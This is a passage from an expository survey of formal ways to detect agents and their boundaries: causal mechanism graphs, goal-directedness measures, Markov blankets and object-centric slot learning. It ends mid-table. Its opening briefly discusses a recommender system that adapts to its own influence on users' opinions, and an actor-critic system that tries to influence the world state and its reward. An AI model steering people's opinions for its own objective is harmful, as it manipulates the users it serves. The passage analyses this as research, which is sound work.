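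The conclusion depends on where the predictions come from. Engineers often fit such models to past clicks. If content began to affect people's opinions differently, the click data would change, which would change the predictions and then the system's policy. The mechanism graph therefore has a path from the way opinions change to the decision rule, and the system adapts to its own influence on people. Everitt and his colleagues probably had another source of predictions in mind, but their graph is the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is trustworthy only if no mechanisms except the decision rules have incoming arrows.

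The rule that turns opinions and content into predicted clicks also adapts, but the method does not classify it as an agent. Predicted clicks have no effects in the graph, so cutting off their effects does not stop the rule from responding, and the second condition for a terminal arrow fails.

The other mistake concerns actor-critic systems, which are two-part learning programs. The critic predicts the reward of each action, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the real reward, and the critic is trained to make its predictions match that reward. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that one could reasonably draw the critic as the only agent. Neither the state nor the reward then lies on the path from the critic's predictions to its utility, so the diagram implies that the system is not trying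 to influence them, although in practice it is.

The experiments give a different graph, with two agents, the actor and the critic. If actions begin to affect the state differently, the critic's best predictions change. The actor's rule stays the same if the critic's rule is held fixed, but changes in response to a change in the critic's rule. An analysis made for a single agent therefore does not apply. Kenton and colleagues also draw a coarser graph that treats the whole system as one agent pursuing the reward. They say this graph is accurate too, but give no argument for it.

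Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, use causal abstraction to argue that the one-agent graph faithfully summarises the two-agent graph. They define an agent as a mechanism that responds rationally under some utility function, whatever the other mechanisms are. Any mechanism meets this definition, because any behaviour is optimal under a utility function that values all outcomes equally. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule also differs between at least two situations, a condition that a rock blocking a pipe fails.

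### Thermostats and frozen policies

Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still turns the heater on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat's rule does not change, Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known that the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

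They treat reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding it, in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the system that includes the training process is an agent. After training, the policy is frozen and generally carries on as before even if its actions start to have different effects, so by itself it is not an agent.

In both cases, whether the system counts as an agent depends on when the experimenter intervenes. Changing the heater before the thermostat is designed affects the thermostat's rule, but making the same change after it is installed does not. So the boundary around an agent extends over time as well as space. A mouse that learns from day to day passes the test on its own, while one that runs right by instinct would pass only if the system also included the evolution that gave it the instinct.

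Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. But we may still learn little about an artefact by classifying it and its makers together as an agent. In the first example the designers do all the adapting, and a hammer together with its designers would count as an agent just as easily. Predicting what a trained policy will do next also requires examining the policy as it is, and a frozen policy can pursue a goal very effectively in the environment it was trained for.

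A system may also fail to adapt because it does not know that anything has changed. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this explicit in its version of the definition, which describes systems that would adapt "if they were aware" that their decisions had a different influence. An experimenter can tell a person about the change, but not a mouse. If the mouse still goes to the right when the cheese has been moved, it may not want cheese, or it may not have found out where the cheese is. To interpret a negative result, the experimenter needs to know how the system learns.

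Adapting well to every change requires a lot of information. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the best policies under a wide range of interventions are enough to reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything upstream of the utility. The proof uses the point at which the best choice changes. Suppose that with probability r the experimenter leaves everything as it is, and otherwise makes the mouse slip and puts the cheese on the right, so that the mouse gets the cheese only by choosing left. Choosing right then has an advantage of 0.4r − (1 − r), which is zero when r is about 0.71. Someone who saw a perfectly adaptive mouse switch at that point could work out the 0.4, the normal advantage of choosing right, without studying the ice or the cheese. The mouse's full set of responses therefore contains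 the same facts as a causal model of its surroundings.

### The list of variables

The method labels variables as decisions or utilities, and the labels depend on which variables the modeller includes. In an example from the paper, a blueprint determines what thermometer a workshop builds, and the thermometer determines whether readings are correct. If the modeller includes all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is its utility, because the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on another scale. If the modeller leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision, because a new scale would lead to a different thermometer. If the modeller leaves out only correctness, the thermometer is the blueprint's utility.

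Kenton and colleagues find all three answers reasonable. The answers do not contradict each other, because the thermometer's mechanism differs between the models. In the first model, the mechanism is how the workshop follows a blueprint, and in the second it is the kind of thermometer that gets made.

The same happens with the biologist who counts the mouse's body as part of the mouse. If the list contains only position and eating, moving the cheese changes the probability that the mouse ends up on the right from 0.75 to 0.25, so position counts as the decision. If the list also contains the choice, position belongs to the environment. The boundary the algorithm finds therefore depends on which variables the modeller includes.

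Garrabrant's factored sets need only a set of worlds and their probabilities. Kenton and colleagues' method needs much more, because someone has to choose the variables and be able to measure and set each one, including the mechanisms. No value of one variable may exclude a value of another, so the variables cannot include both the mouse's position and a fuller description that contains it. Kenton and colleagues leave open when observation alone would be enough to find agents. Their method does provide a test for agency, which factored sets lack.

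The experiments also need someone to carry them out. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) assigns to each causal system an agent who decides on the interventions, and takes agents as primitive. If interventions always require an agent, Kenton and colleagues rely on an agent outside the model to explain the agents inside it. This matters less in practice, since a human experimenter can test a mouse without a theory of experimenters. We can also treat an intervention as any outside event that changes one mechanism and leaves the others alone, such as a flood that carries away the cheese.

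### Evidence from behaviour alone

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) try to recognise agents without changing a system's mechanisms. They compare two ways of predicting the system's behaviour. One treats it as a device that maps inputs to outputs, and the other as an agent that pursues a goal, perhaps imperfectly. They give each description a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to update on what the system does. Kenton and colleagues describe this as asking whether a goal allows a shorter description of the behaviour.

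In the experiments, a triangle moves through a grid of walls and four coloured balloons. In the device models, the triangle's next move depends on its last move and the contents of the square in front. In the agent models, the triangle tries to reach one of the balloons. When the triangle runs in circles or follows the walls, it is almost certainly a device. When it goes straight to a balloon, the probability that it is a device falls to about one in a thousand. A triangle that takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counts as an agent, because reaching the balloon by accident is so unlikely. Both kinds of model fit random movement badly, and the method gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

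This approach classifies the borderline cases quite differently. Orseau and colleagues consider a thermostat "on the knife edge", because the mechanical description "heat when it is cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the target". They think there is a strong case for describing the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead, as an agent. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that such a frozen network is an agent by itself.

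The disagreement arises because one approach looks for the shortest description of what a system does, while the other considers what the system would do if its actions had other effects. Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the first approach. A choice between left and right already has such a short description that adding a goal cannot shorten it, and a system may fit a goal by accident, like the rock in the pipe. If the ice never changed, the clockwork toy and a mouse that always goes right would get the same probability of being agents, however long one watched them. Orseau and colleagues also assume that the system is clearly identified and its inputs and outputs are known, so somebody has to draw the boundary before the calculation starts.

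*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a number. For each level of skill at which a system might pursue a utility function, the method models the system as acting as randomly as that level allows. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess does, where accuracy is the average logarithm of the probability given to the action taken.

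In one example, a mouse sees cheese on the left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best model predicts this with probability 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A uniform guess gets ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

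The measure can be computed for small problems, but larger ones may take too much computation. MacDermott and colleagues tested it in a grid of 40 squares with a cliff and a gusting wind. As they made an otherwise optimal policy act more randomly, its score with respect to the true reward fell from 2.4 to nearly zero. When they lengthened the goal region, which made it easier to reach, the scores of optimal policies fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four.

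They criticise Kenton and colleagues for not saying what makes a variable a mechanism. In their example, the cheese's side can be an ordinary variable that changes from run to run, or a mechanism to which the mouse adapts. The causal structure is the same, but the algorithm finds an agent only in the second version. Kenton and colleagues could reply that every variable should have a mechanism, as with the mouse that smells the cheese. The experimenter could then arrange that the mouse gets cheese only by walking away from it, and see whether its rule changes. This would repair the example, but under the definition the modeller would still have to say which changes are changes of mechanism.

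However, the score depends on the circumstances in which it is measured, and two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different places. Unlike terminal arrows, the score also cannot separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that when one variable d-separates the decision from a later variable, the system appears at least as goal-directed towards the separating variable as towards the later one. The mouse on the ice therefore scores at least as high for its position as for eating. They suggest that the interventions of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from false ones, but leave combining the two methods to future work.

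### Is agency relative?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no measurement of agency can avoid choices like these. Their "reference frame" is broader than a Cartesian frame and consists of four commitments:

- a boundary around the system;
- a way to tell whether the system is the source of its actions, such as a set of causal variables;
- a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful;
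- a choice of which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

The second commitment relies on the work of Kenton and colleagues, whose method can find an agent in a system when given one list of variables and no agent when given another. The third is necessary because one can describe anything as pursuing a goal. One could say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so.

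The fourth applies to the adaptation test. A mouse that follows the smell goes left on some days and right on others. This is adaptation if any change of action counts, but not if only a change of rule counts, because the mouse follows the same rule every day. Kenton and colleagues take the second view, which is partly why a frozen policy fails their test even though it reacts to everything it observes.

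Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is more than their examples show. Once the variables and mechanisms are fixed, whether moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule does not depend on what the modeller wants. Some frames may also be better than others. They suggest choosing the frame that predicts or explains most, and leave the comparison of such principles to later research. Their argument is philosophical, and they give no formal proof.

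Two other works from 2026 look for stronger evidence of agency inside the system. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from outward behaviour alone is circular, and that behaviour can mislead about the processes that produce it. Interventions answer part of this objection, because they reveal when a toy only happens to go the right way. But a decision rule in a mechanism graph is still a summary of behaviour, and two systems with the same rule can work very differently inside.

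*A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes a biological criterion that defines agency as a system's own anticipatory adjustment of how an organism and its environment interact. Because the adjustment must come from the system itself, the criterion seems to exclude a thermostat whose designers do the adapting. A mouse that learns where the cheese is would fit much better. But since the criterion refers to an organism and its environment, it needs some account of what separates the two.

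## Markov blankets: a boundary drawn by conditional independence

Another way to separate an organism from its environment is to look for the variables through which each affects the other. Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988, in his work on reasoning under uncertainty. The Markov blanket of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule for finding the blanket in a causal graph. If the graph shows every independence in the probabilities, the blanket is unique and consists of the variable's parents (direct causes), its children (direct effects) and its children's other parents.

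In the mouse's graph, the choice has no parents. Its only child is the position, whose other parent is the slip, so the blanket of the choice consists of the position and the slip. The slip is included because the position is a collider. By the same rule, the blanket of the slip consists of the position and the choice, so the ice has the same kind of boundary as the mouse in this graph.

The choice has more than one Markov blanket here, because some of the mouse's variables are functions of others. Which side the cheese is on and whether the mouse ate determine where the mouse ended up, and its final position and whether it slipped determine its choice. Cheese, eating and slip therefore also screen the choice off from everything else, and no two of them are enough.

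### Internal, sensory, active and external states

*Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013) uses Markov blankets to describe living things, as part of Friston's free energy principle. Friston argues that if the parts of a system affect each other only at short range, the states of remote parts must be conditionally independent, which creates a blanket between an inside and an outside. The inside will then appear to minimise free energy, an upper bound on how statistically surprising the blanket's states are. Bayesian inference minimises the same quantity, so the inside will appear to model its surroundings and act on them.

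His version divides a system into internal states μ, sensory states s, active states a and external states η. The sensory and active states form the blanket. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* defines it by two missing influences: internal states do not cause sensory states, and external states do not cause active states. The independence condition is

p(μ, η | s, a) = p(μ | s, a) · p(η | s, a).

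We can apply this to the mouse by adding a smell and an urge to go left or right. The cheese affects the smell, the smell affects the urge, and the urge affects the direction the mouse chooses. Suppose the smell comes from the side with the cheese with probability 0.8, and the urge matches the smell with probability 0.9. If the cheese is on the right, the mouse has an urge to go right with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If the cheese is on the left, the probability is 0.26, so the urge and the cheese's location are dependent. But if the smell comes from the right, the probability of an urge to go right is 0.9 wherever the cheese is. Learning which direction the mouse chooses changes this probability, but it is still the same whichever side the cheese is on.

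Smell and direction therefore form a blanket around the urge. The cheese, the slip, the mouse's position and whether it eats are external. To include the body inside the boundary, a biologist would have to choose a different set of internal states.

Friston also had to choose the internal particles in his simulation of a "primordial soup". *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. Particles move through a fluid under Newtonian and electrochemical forces, and a third of them exert no electrochemical force on the others. Friston recorded which particles affected which, and designated the eight most densely coupled as internal. He then found their Markov blanket, which consists of their parents, children and co-parents. He called the blanket particles with external parents sensory and the rest active.

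The blanket particles surround the internal ones like a cell membrane, as expected when most forces are short-range. Bruineberg and colleagues object that the graph omits the Newtonian forces for no clear reason, and that the graph would change with a different threshold for counting two particles as connected. Someone must also decide how many particles belong inside the boundary before the procedure can find it.

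### Boundaries that leak

Real boundaries are rarely perfect, so the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch defines a boundary in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* as an "approximate directed Markov blanket". He divides the state of the world into the viscera V (the inside of a living system), an active boundary A, a passive boundary P and the environment E. The viscera mainly control the active boundary, and the environment mainly controls the passive one. The state changes in steps, and each state depends only on the one before.

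Critch measures leaks with conditional mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another when a third is already known. It is zero exactly when the two are conditionally independent. With primes for the next time step, the two leaks are:

- infiltration, the information that E gives about V′ and A′ when V, A and P are known;
- exfiltration, the information that V gives about P′ and E′ when A, P and E are known.

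He combines each over time, for example by taking an average or a maximum.

Suppose the floor is extra cold on a random half of the steps, and the mouse's senses do not register this. On those steps the cold numbs its brain, so its urge matches the smell with probability 0.8 instead of 0.9. The infiltration is then about 0.014 bits per step. It would be a full bit if the cold alone decided between left and right.

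A decision rule, in Critch's sense, takes V, A and P and gives probabilities for V′ and A′. The environment is not an input, so the rule can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. The system survives as a decision-maker as long as some such rule describes it well, so its own actions must not make the rule inaccurate. A boundary can be crossed without being violated, as when two single-celled organisms open up to exchange DNA and each may be following its own rule.

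Critch compares his model to a Cartesian frame extended through time, with the agent split into viscera and boundary. He accepts much of Friston's picture but rejects the idea that organisms minimise free energy, partly because many settle for what is good enough.

### Detecting a boundary that moves

A fixed set of variables cannot always mark the boundary of a moving animal. Suppose the variables record what is in each square at each moment. If the mouse may run either way, the variables that surround it when it runs one way do not surround it when it runs the other. Beck and Ramstead (2025) therefore let the elements of a system change roles in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*.

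The independence condition applies to whole histories. If the inside and the outside affect each other only through the boundary, anyone who knows the boundary's full history can treat them as separate systems driven by the same known input. Knowing only the boundary's present state is generally not enough, because both sides may still depend on its earlier states.

Almost anything has a blanket in this sense, including a single particle at a single moment. Beck and Ramstead add a principle of parsimony and look for the blankets that give the simplest description of the whole system. Their algorithm takes a series of measurements for each small element, such as the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at each point of a burning fuse. For one object, it fits the following model:

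1. Three sets of hidden variables summarise the environment (s), the boundary (b) and the object (z). They change by a linear rule plus noise, and the rule has zeros wherever s would directly affect z, or z would affect s.
2. Each element has a label at each moment: environment, boundary or object. An element can change its label, but it can pass between environment and object only by way of the boundary.
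3. The label determines which hidden variables produce the element's measurements. Elements with the same label can have different roles, so burned and unburned fuse can both be environment.

To fit the model, the algorithm estimates the probability of each label from the current hidden variables, re-estimates the hidden variables from the labels, and then updates the rules. In the experiments, it repeated this cycle 50 times. Different runs can give different answers, so Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the highest evidence lower bound, a score that rewards a good fit and penalises complexity.

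They tested it on four simulated systems. In three of them, the model contained a single object:

| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, most common answer | Moving balls | Balls briefly passing on a collision | Balls nearly at rest |
| Newton's cradle, second answer | Balls swinging on one side | Balls nearly at rest | Balls swinging on the other side |
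| Burning fuse | Flame | Front and back of the reaction zone | Burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor (a point circling chaotically around two centres) | The point near one centre | The point crossing over | The point near the other centre |

An older method that keeps the blanket fixed always picked the middle ball of the cradle as the object, whichever balls were moving. The new method also followed a flame along the fuse until it went out. In the fourth test, a swarm of particles formed something like a cell. The model allowed eleven objects, and the algorithm used five: the initial disorder, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. After the membrane grew whip-like arms, the algorithm treated it as a new object.

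These results show that the labels can follow a thing whose matter changes. They are weaker evidence that the algorithm finds the right boundary, since Beck and Ramstead judge the labels mainly by whether they match human intuition. The Lorenz test has only one point, so the labels separate phases of its motion instead of parts of a system. On the fuse, some runs labeled the burned part as the object, though these runs scored lower. The score at least gives a reason to prefer one boundary to another, which Cartesian frames do not.

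Beck and Ramstead also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction, since it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels soon become uninformative without new data. It also doesn't identify which side is an agent, because its equations treat object and environment alike and the boundary's statistics describe each side's responses to the other equally fully.

*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extends the algorithm to product design. A designer specifies what a surface should do, and the score penalises boundaries whose predicted behaviour doesn't match. In a computed demonstration where the data were weak, these requirements had the most influence on the type of boundary. This is useful for designing a cup, but it also means two people with different purposes could get different boundaries from the same data.

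### One distribution or all of them

A Markov blanket found in data is a property of one probability distribution. Suppose an observer records only the mouse's slip and its position. If the mouse chooses each side half the time, slip and position are independent, so the slip has an empty blanket. If the mouse chooses the right side with probability 0.6, the slip's blanket is the position, although the ice has not changed. Conditional orthogonality in a factored set does not depend on these probabilities, because it requires independence in every distribution that keeps the factors independent.

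Critch's infiltration has the same limitation. If the floor were always extra cold, infiltration would be zero because the floor would never vary, yet warming the floor would still change the mouse's urge. A blanket that follows from d-separation is more robust because it depends only on the arrows. Smell and direction screen off the urge whatever the probabilities, and the corresponding factored set gives the same result.

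A Markov blanket is also defined relative to a list of variables. If every partition counted as a variable, as in a factored set, the choice would have a great many blankets, because any set of other variables that determines the choice also screens it off from the rest.

### Contour lines and rivers

Bruineberg and colleagues accept Markov blankets as a tool for inference but object to treating a feature of a model as a physical border. They compare this to mistaking a contour line on a map for something in the landscape, like a river. They call the statistical tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical border a "Friston blanket". *Multiscale integration* gives an example of the second when it identifies a cell's Markov blanket with its outer membrane.

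Their main example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can trigger the spinal neurons that make the leg kick. If the command is the internal state, the hammer is a co-parent and falls inside its blanket, but nobody would count the hammer as part of the patient. Making the spinal neurons internal does not help, because the blanket then includes the leg's movement and a kick from somebody else that moves the leg directly.

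A defender could reply that this graph breaks Friston's rule, because an external hammer directly affects an active state. Adding the stretched tendon as a sensory state between the hammer and the neurons would fix the graph. But this repair supports a second objection by Bruineberg and colleagues, that conditional independence depends on the model. The modeler has to decide how finely to describe the chain of causes, and can nearly always find a cause closer to the brain.

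In their commentary *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from a modelling device, but argue that the two readings are ends of a continuum, which a sharp distinction hides. Another commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket can settle whether the mind extends beyond the head. Beck and Ramstead give up the strong claim. They hold that labelling something an object has no special metaphysical significance and is justified if it helps to predict and compress what we observe. This answers the charge of confusing map and territory, but it makes the boundary depend partly on what the observer measures.

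### Stones, flames and chemical spots

Critics have said both that blankets exclude too much and that they exclude too little. Flames were a standard example of excluding too much, because fuel passes through a flame and no fixed set of particles forms its edge. Beck and Ramstead answer that the edge can move. On a fuse, it can be the point where the temperature reaches ignition, whichever piece of fuse is there.

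That answer makes the second complaint worse, since stones have edges too. Proponents largely accept this. *On Bayesian mechanics*, a 2023 paper that Ramstead co-wrote, states that "essentially all physical systems feature Markov blankets". It cites results for a broad class of random systems, in which the probability of finding a blanket approaches one as the system grows. Beck and Ramstead would classify a stone by its type of boundary, which moves but keeps its shape and encloses no significant internal states. *A Matter of Time* uses blankets but denies that having one makes a system alive or an agent. Distinguishing the mouse from the stone would still require something like the adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues.

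Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?*, tested the independence condition on simulated chemical spots that grow, divide, compete and die. He compared the average concentration of a chemical inside each spot with that in a ring outside it. Their mutual information was 0.075 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Conditioning on a good blanket would bring this close to zero, but conditioning on the flow of chemicals across the spot's edge raised it to 0.130. The flow depends on the concentrations on both sides, so it is a collider. Conditioning on the concentrations at the edge lowered the mutual information only to 0.061.

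When Pearson conditioned on a thicker band, about one spot radius wide, almost no dependence remained between the spot and what lay beyond the band. But the same was true of disks of equal size placed where there was no spot, and these needed a thinner band. Diffusion therefore produces this kind of screening everywhere, so screening does not distinguish the spots from their surroundings. Pearson's test uses averages at a single moment, so it does not refute Beck and Ramstead's condition, which concerns whole histories.

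## Object-centric learning: from pixels to things

Beck and Ramstead's algorithm starts from quantities that somebody chose to measure, such as the temperature at each point of a fuse. A camera above the mouse on the ice records only pixels, and no pixel stands for the mouse, because a pixel in the right-hand square is grey when the mouse is there and white when it isn't. Object-centric learning trains a neural network to turn images into a separate description of each thing in them, usually without labels. The network stores each description in a slot, which is a list of numbers. Ideally, one slot would describe the mouse, another the cheese and a third the ice.

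### How slots divide an image

Many current methods build on slot attention, which Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced for still images. It works as follows:

1. An image-processing network turns the picture into a set of feature vectors. Each describes one patch of the picture and includes the patch's position.
2. The method draws K slots at random from a single normal distribution, whose mean and spread it learns in training.
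3. It scores every feature against every slot, and converts each feature's scores into shares that add up to one across the slots.
4. Each slot receives an average of the features, weighted by its shares.
5. A small network, the same for all slots, combines this average with the slot's previous value.
6. Steps 3 to 5 run three times in all.

Step 3 makes the slots compete for each feature. Slot j's share of a feature is e to the power of slot j's score, divided by the sum of e to the power of each slot's score. Suppose a patch of grey fur has scores of 2, 0 and 0 with three slots. The first slot gets a share of 0.79 and the others get 0.11 each. If the second slot's score also rises to 2, the first slot's share falls to 0.47, although its own score has not changed. Because each feature's shares add up to one, every part of the picture is divided among the slots.

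Locatello and colleagues compare the procedure to a clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the cluster centres. After the first round, a slot may still mix parts of several objects, but by the second, the slots have usually begun to specialise.

The model learns without labels by using a second network to redraw the picture from the slots. This network turns each slot separately into a coloured image and a mask, which gives the slot's weight at each pixel and so shows which pixels the slot accounts for. The weighted images add up to the full picture, and training reduces the difference between this picture and the original.

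The slots are interchangeable. Starting them in a different order only reorders the results, so no slot is reserved for a particular kind of object, such as mice. This also lets the method handle scenes with more objects than the training scenes had, by drawing more slots.

Locatello and colleagues measured success with the adjusted Rand index, leaving out the background. The index compares two ways of grouping pixels and is about 0 for random groupings and 100% for identical ones. Slot attention scored 98.8% on computer-drawn scenes with up to six objects, 91.3% on overlapping flat shapes and 99.5% on simple block figures. An earlier method, IODINE, scored 98.8%, 76.7% and 99.2%, but took about a week to train on the first set, compared with a day for slot attention on the same type of hardware.

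These scenes were easy by today's standards, and Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures. The 99.5% figure also excludes one of five training runs, in which the network divided the pictures into stripes instead of objects. That run redrew its training images noticeably worse than the others, so one could spot the failure without knowing the correct division. But it raises the question of when redrawing images well guarantees that a network has found the objects.

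### What images alone can settle

An earlier paper, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), considers a related problem, in which a few independent, continuous factors generate the images and a network must recover those factors from the images alone. It proves that this is impossible without further assumptions about the images and the network.

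The idea of the proof is easiest to see with a normal distribution. Let a be the position of the mouse along a line and b the position of the cheese, and suppose they are independent standard normal variables. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and standard normal. Any picture computable from a and b is also computable from u and v, so a network that stores u and v accounts for the images exactly as well as one that stores a and b. Yet if only the mouse moves, both u and v change, so neither describes a single object. The theorem extends this to any continuous distribution with two or more independent factors, and shows there are always infinitely many such alternatives.

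Garrabrant's inference from independence is compatible with this result because he uses a finite set of worlds. The construction behind the result needs a way to reshuffle the worlds that leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the table of choice and position for a mouse that chooses right 60% of the time, the four worlds have probabilities 0.45, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.30. Because these are all different, every reshuffling changes some of them. If the four worlds were equally likely, all 24 reshufflings would preserve the probabilities, and his method fails in that case. With continuous factors, a reshuffling that preserves the probabilities always exists.

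In the 2018 paper, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no way to pick out the good networks without labels, and no evidence that separating the factors reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks. The goal may still be achievable, because real images may have a structure that a method can exploit.

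*Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) looks for this structure in how a scene produces an image. It assumes that each object has a true slot containing its properties, and that a smooth, reversible function f turns all the slots together into the image. Two conditions on f replace the assumption of independence.

The function is *compositional* if, in any given scene, each pixel responds to small changes in at most one slot.

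The function that maps slots to pixels is *irreducible* if no object's pixels can be divided into two groups that carry separate information. Brady and colleagues measure the information in a group of pixels by the number of independent ways that small changes to the slot can alter them (the rank of a matrix of derivatives). However one divides the object, the number for the whole must be smaller than the sum of the numbers for the two groups. Suppose the mouse's only property is its position. Moving the mouse changes the pixels of its head in one way and those of its tail in one way, but the head and tail move together, so the whole mouse also changes in only one way. Since 1 is less than 1 + 1, the head and tail belong to one object. If a single slot contained the positions of both the mouse and the cheese, the pixels of each could change in one way and all of them together in two. Since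 2 equals 1 + 1, that slot would contain two objects.

Under these conditions, Brady and colleagues prove that a network recovers the true slots if it reconstructs every image exactly from its own slots and its redrawing function is also compositional. The slots' order and the way they encode the properties remain undetermined. To see why the network recovers the true slots, suppose it puts pixels from the mouse and the cheese into the same slot. Describing both objects fully would take more room than one slot has. The network has exactly as much room in total as the true slots, so it must store some information about one of these pixels in another slot. Two slots then affect the same pixel, so the redrawing function is not compositional.

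The theorem does not require the objects to be statistically independent, which is an advantage because objects rarely are. For example, a scene with a coffee cup is more likely to contain a table, even though the cup and the table are separate objects.

Brady and colleagues tested the result on artificial data with 180 networks. The networks that reconstructed the data accurately and kept the slots' effects apart also recovered the true slots well. The team then trained slot attention and two other methods on images of two to four simple shapes and found the same general pattern.

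These methods break one of the theorem's assumptions because they give each slot 16 numbers for an object with only five properties. The slots stored information about other objects in some of the extra space, and the part of the network that redraws the image presumably didn't use that information. So a slot can have a clean outline and still contain information about neighbouring objects.

Translucent objects, reflections and objects that partly cover one another all break the compositional condition. In the film of the mouse, a pixel in the right-hand square may show fur in one scene and cheese in another. The theorem allows every combination of slot values, including one that puts the mouse and the cheese at that pixel together, where both would affect it. It therefore applies strictly only if no combination lets the mouse and the cheese affect the same pixel.

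*Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up, gives conditions under which a network trained on some combinations of objects also handles new ones. The redrawing function must meet a condition, and the network must be consistent, meaning that when it draws an image from a set of slots, it recovers the same slots from that image. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this result on artificial images too.

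### Slots and factors

A slot model has much the same form as a factored space model. It takes the product of the sets of possible values for each slot, and a function maps each combination of values to an image. Garrabrant and colleagues use images as a motivating example because an object's position is a function of the pixels, and causal graphs deal badly with variables that are functions of other variables.

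The main difference between factors and slots is that only factors must be independent. The mouse has a single habit of either following or avoiding the smell of cheese. If it usually follows the smell, the mouse and the cheese tend to be on the same side, so their slots are statistically dependent and cannot both be factors. In the factored set for this mouse, its position depends on the habit, the slip and the side of the cheese, so the cheese comes strictly before the position in structural time. A slot model stores both the position and the cheese but gives no order between them. Its slots are therefore better understood as variables computed from the factors than as the factors themselves.

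Brady and colleagues also require the image to determine every slot. A factored space model allows several combinations of factors to give the same observation, so it can include causes that are never observed. It can also represent a pixel that depends on both the mouse and the cheese by putting both in the pixel's history.

Garrabrant relies on independences in the probabilities and allows any function from factors to observations, while Brady and colleagues rely on the form of that function and allow almost any probabilities. Their assumption is easier to defend for photographs, where most pixels do show one thing, than for the medical symptoms or mathematical statements that Garrabrant has in mind. It also doesn't help with variables that aren't located anywhere in the image.

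### Segmentation as a rival

Researchers have since moved slot methods from toy scenes to photographs and video. According to the survey in *QASA* (2026), the DINOSAUR method extended this approach to real images by having the slots reconstruct the features of a large pretrained vision network instead of raw pixels. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes later methods that follow objects through a video, for instance by using motion and depth, or by training a slot to match its counterpart in other frames.

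Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* that slot methods still rely too much on low-level features such as colour and capture shapes and contours poorly. *CTRL-O* (2025) addresses another limitation, which is that a user can choose the number of slots but cannot direct one of them to a particular object, such as "a cat". The usual methods impose one fixed division of the scene into objects and parts, while *CTRL-O* lets the user guide the division with words. This flexibility is useful because whether a mouse and its tail are one thing or two depends on what one wants to know, but it leaves the user to decide some of the boundaries.

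The most serious challenge comes from general segmentation models, which learn from images with object masks to outline objects in new images. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares two of them, HQES and SAM, with three slot methods on Movi-C and Movi-E, two sets of artificial scenes with realistic scanned objects. Movi-C has 3 to 10 objects per scene, and Movi-E has 11 to 23. "Separation" in the table is the adjusted Rand index without the background. "Fit" is the mean best overlap, which also measures how closely the masks follow the objects. Both are percentages.

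| Method | Movi-C, separation | Movi-C, fit | Movi-E, separation | Movi-E, fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
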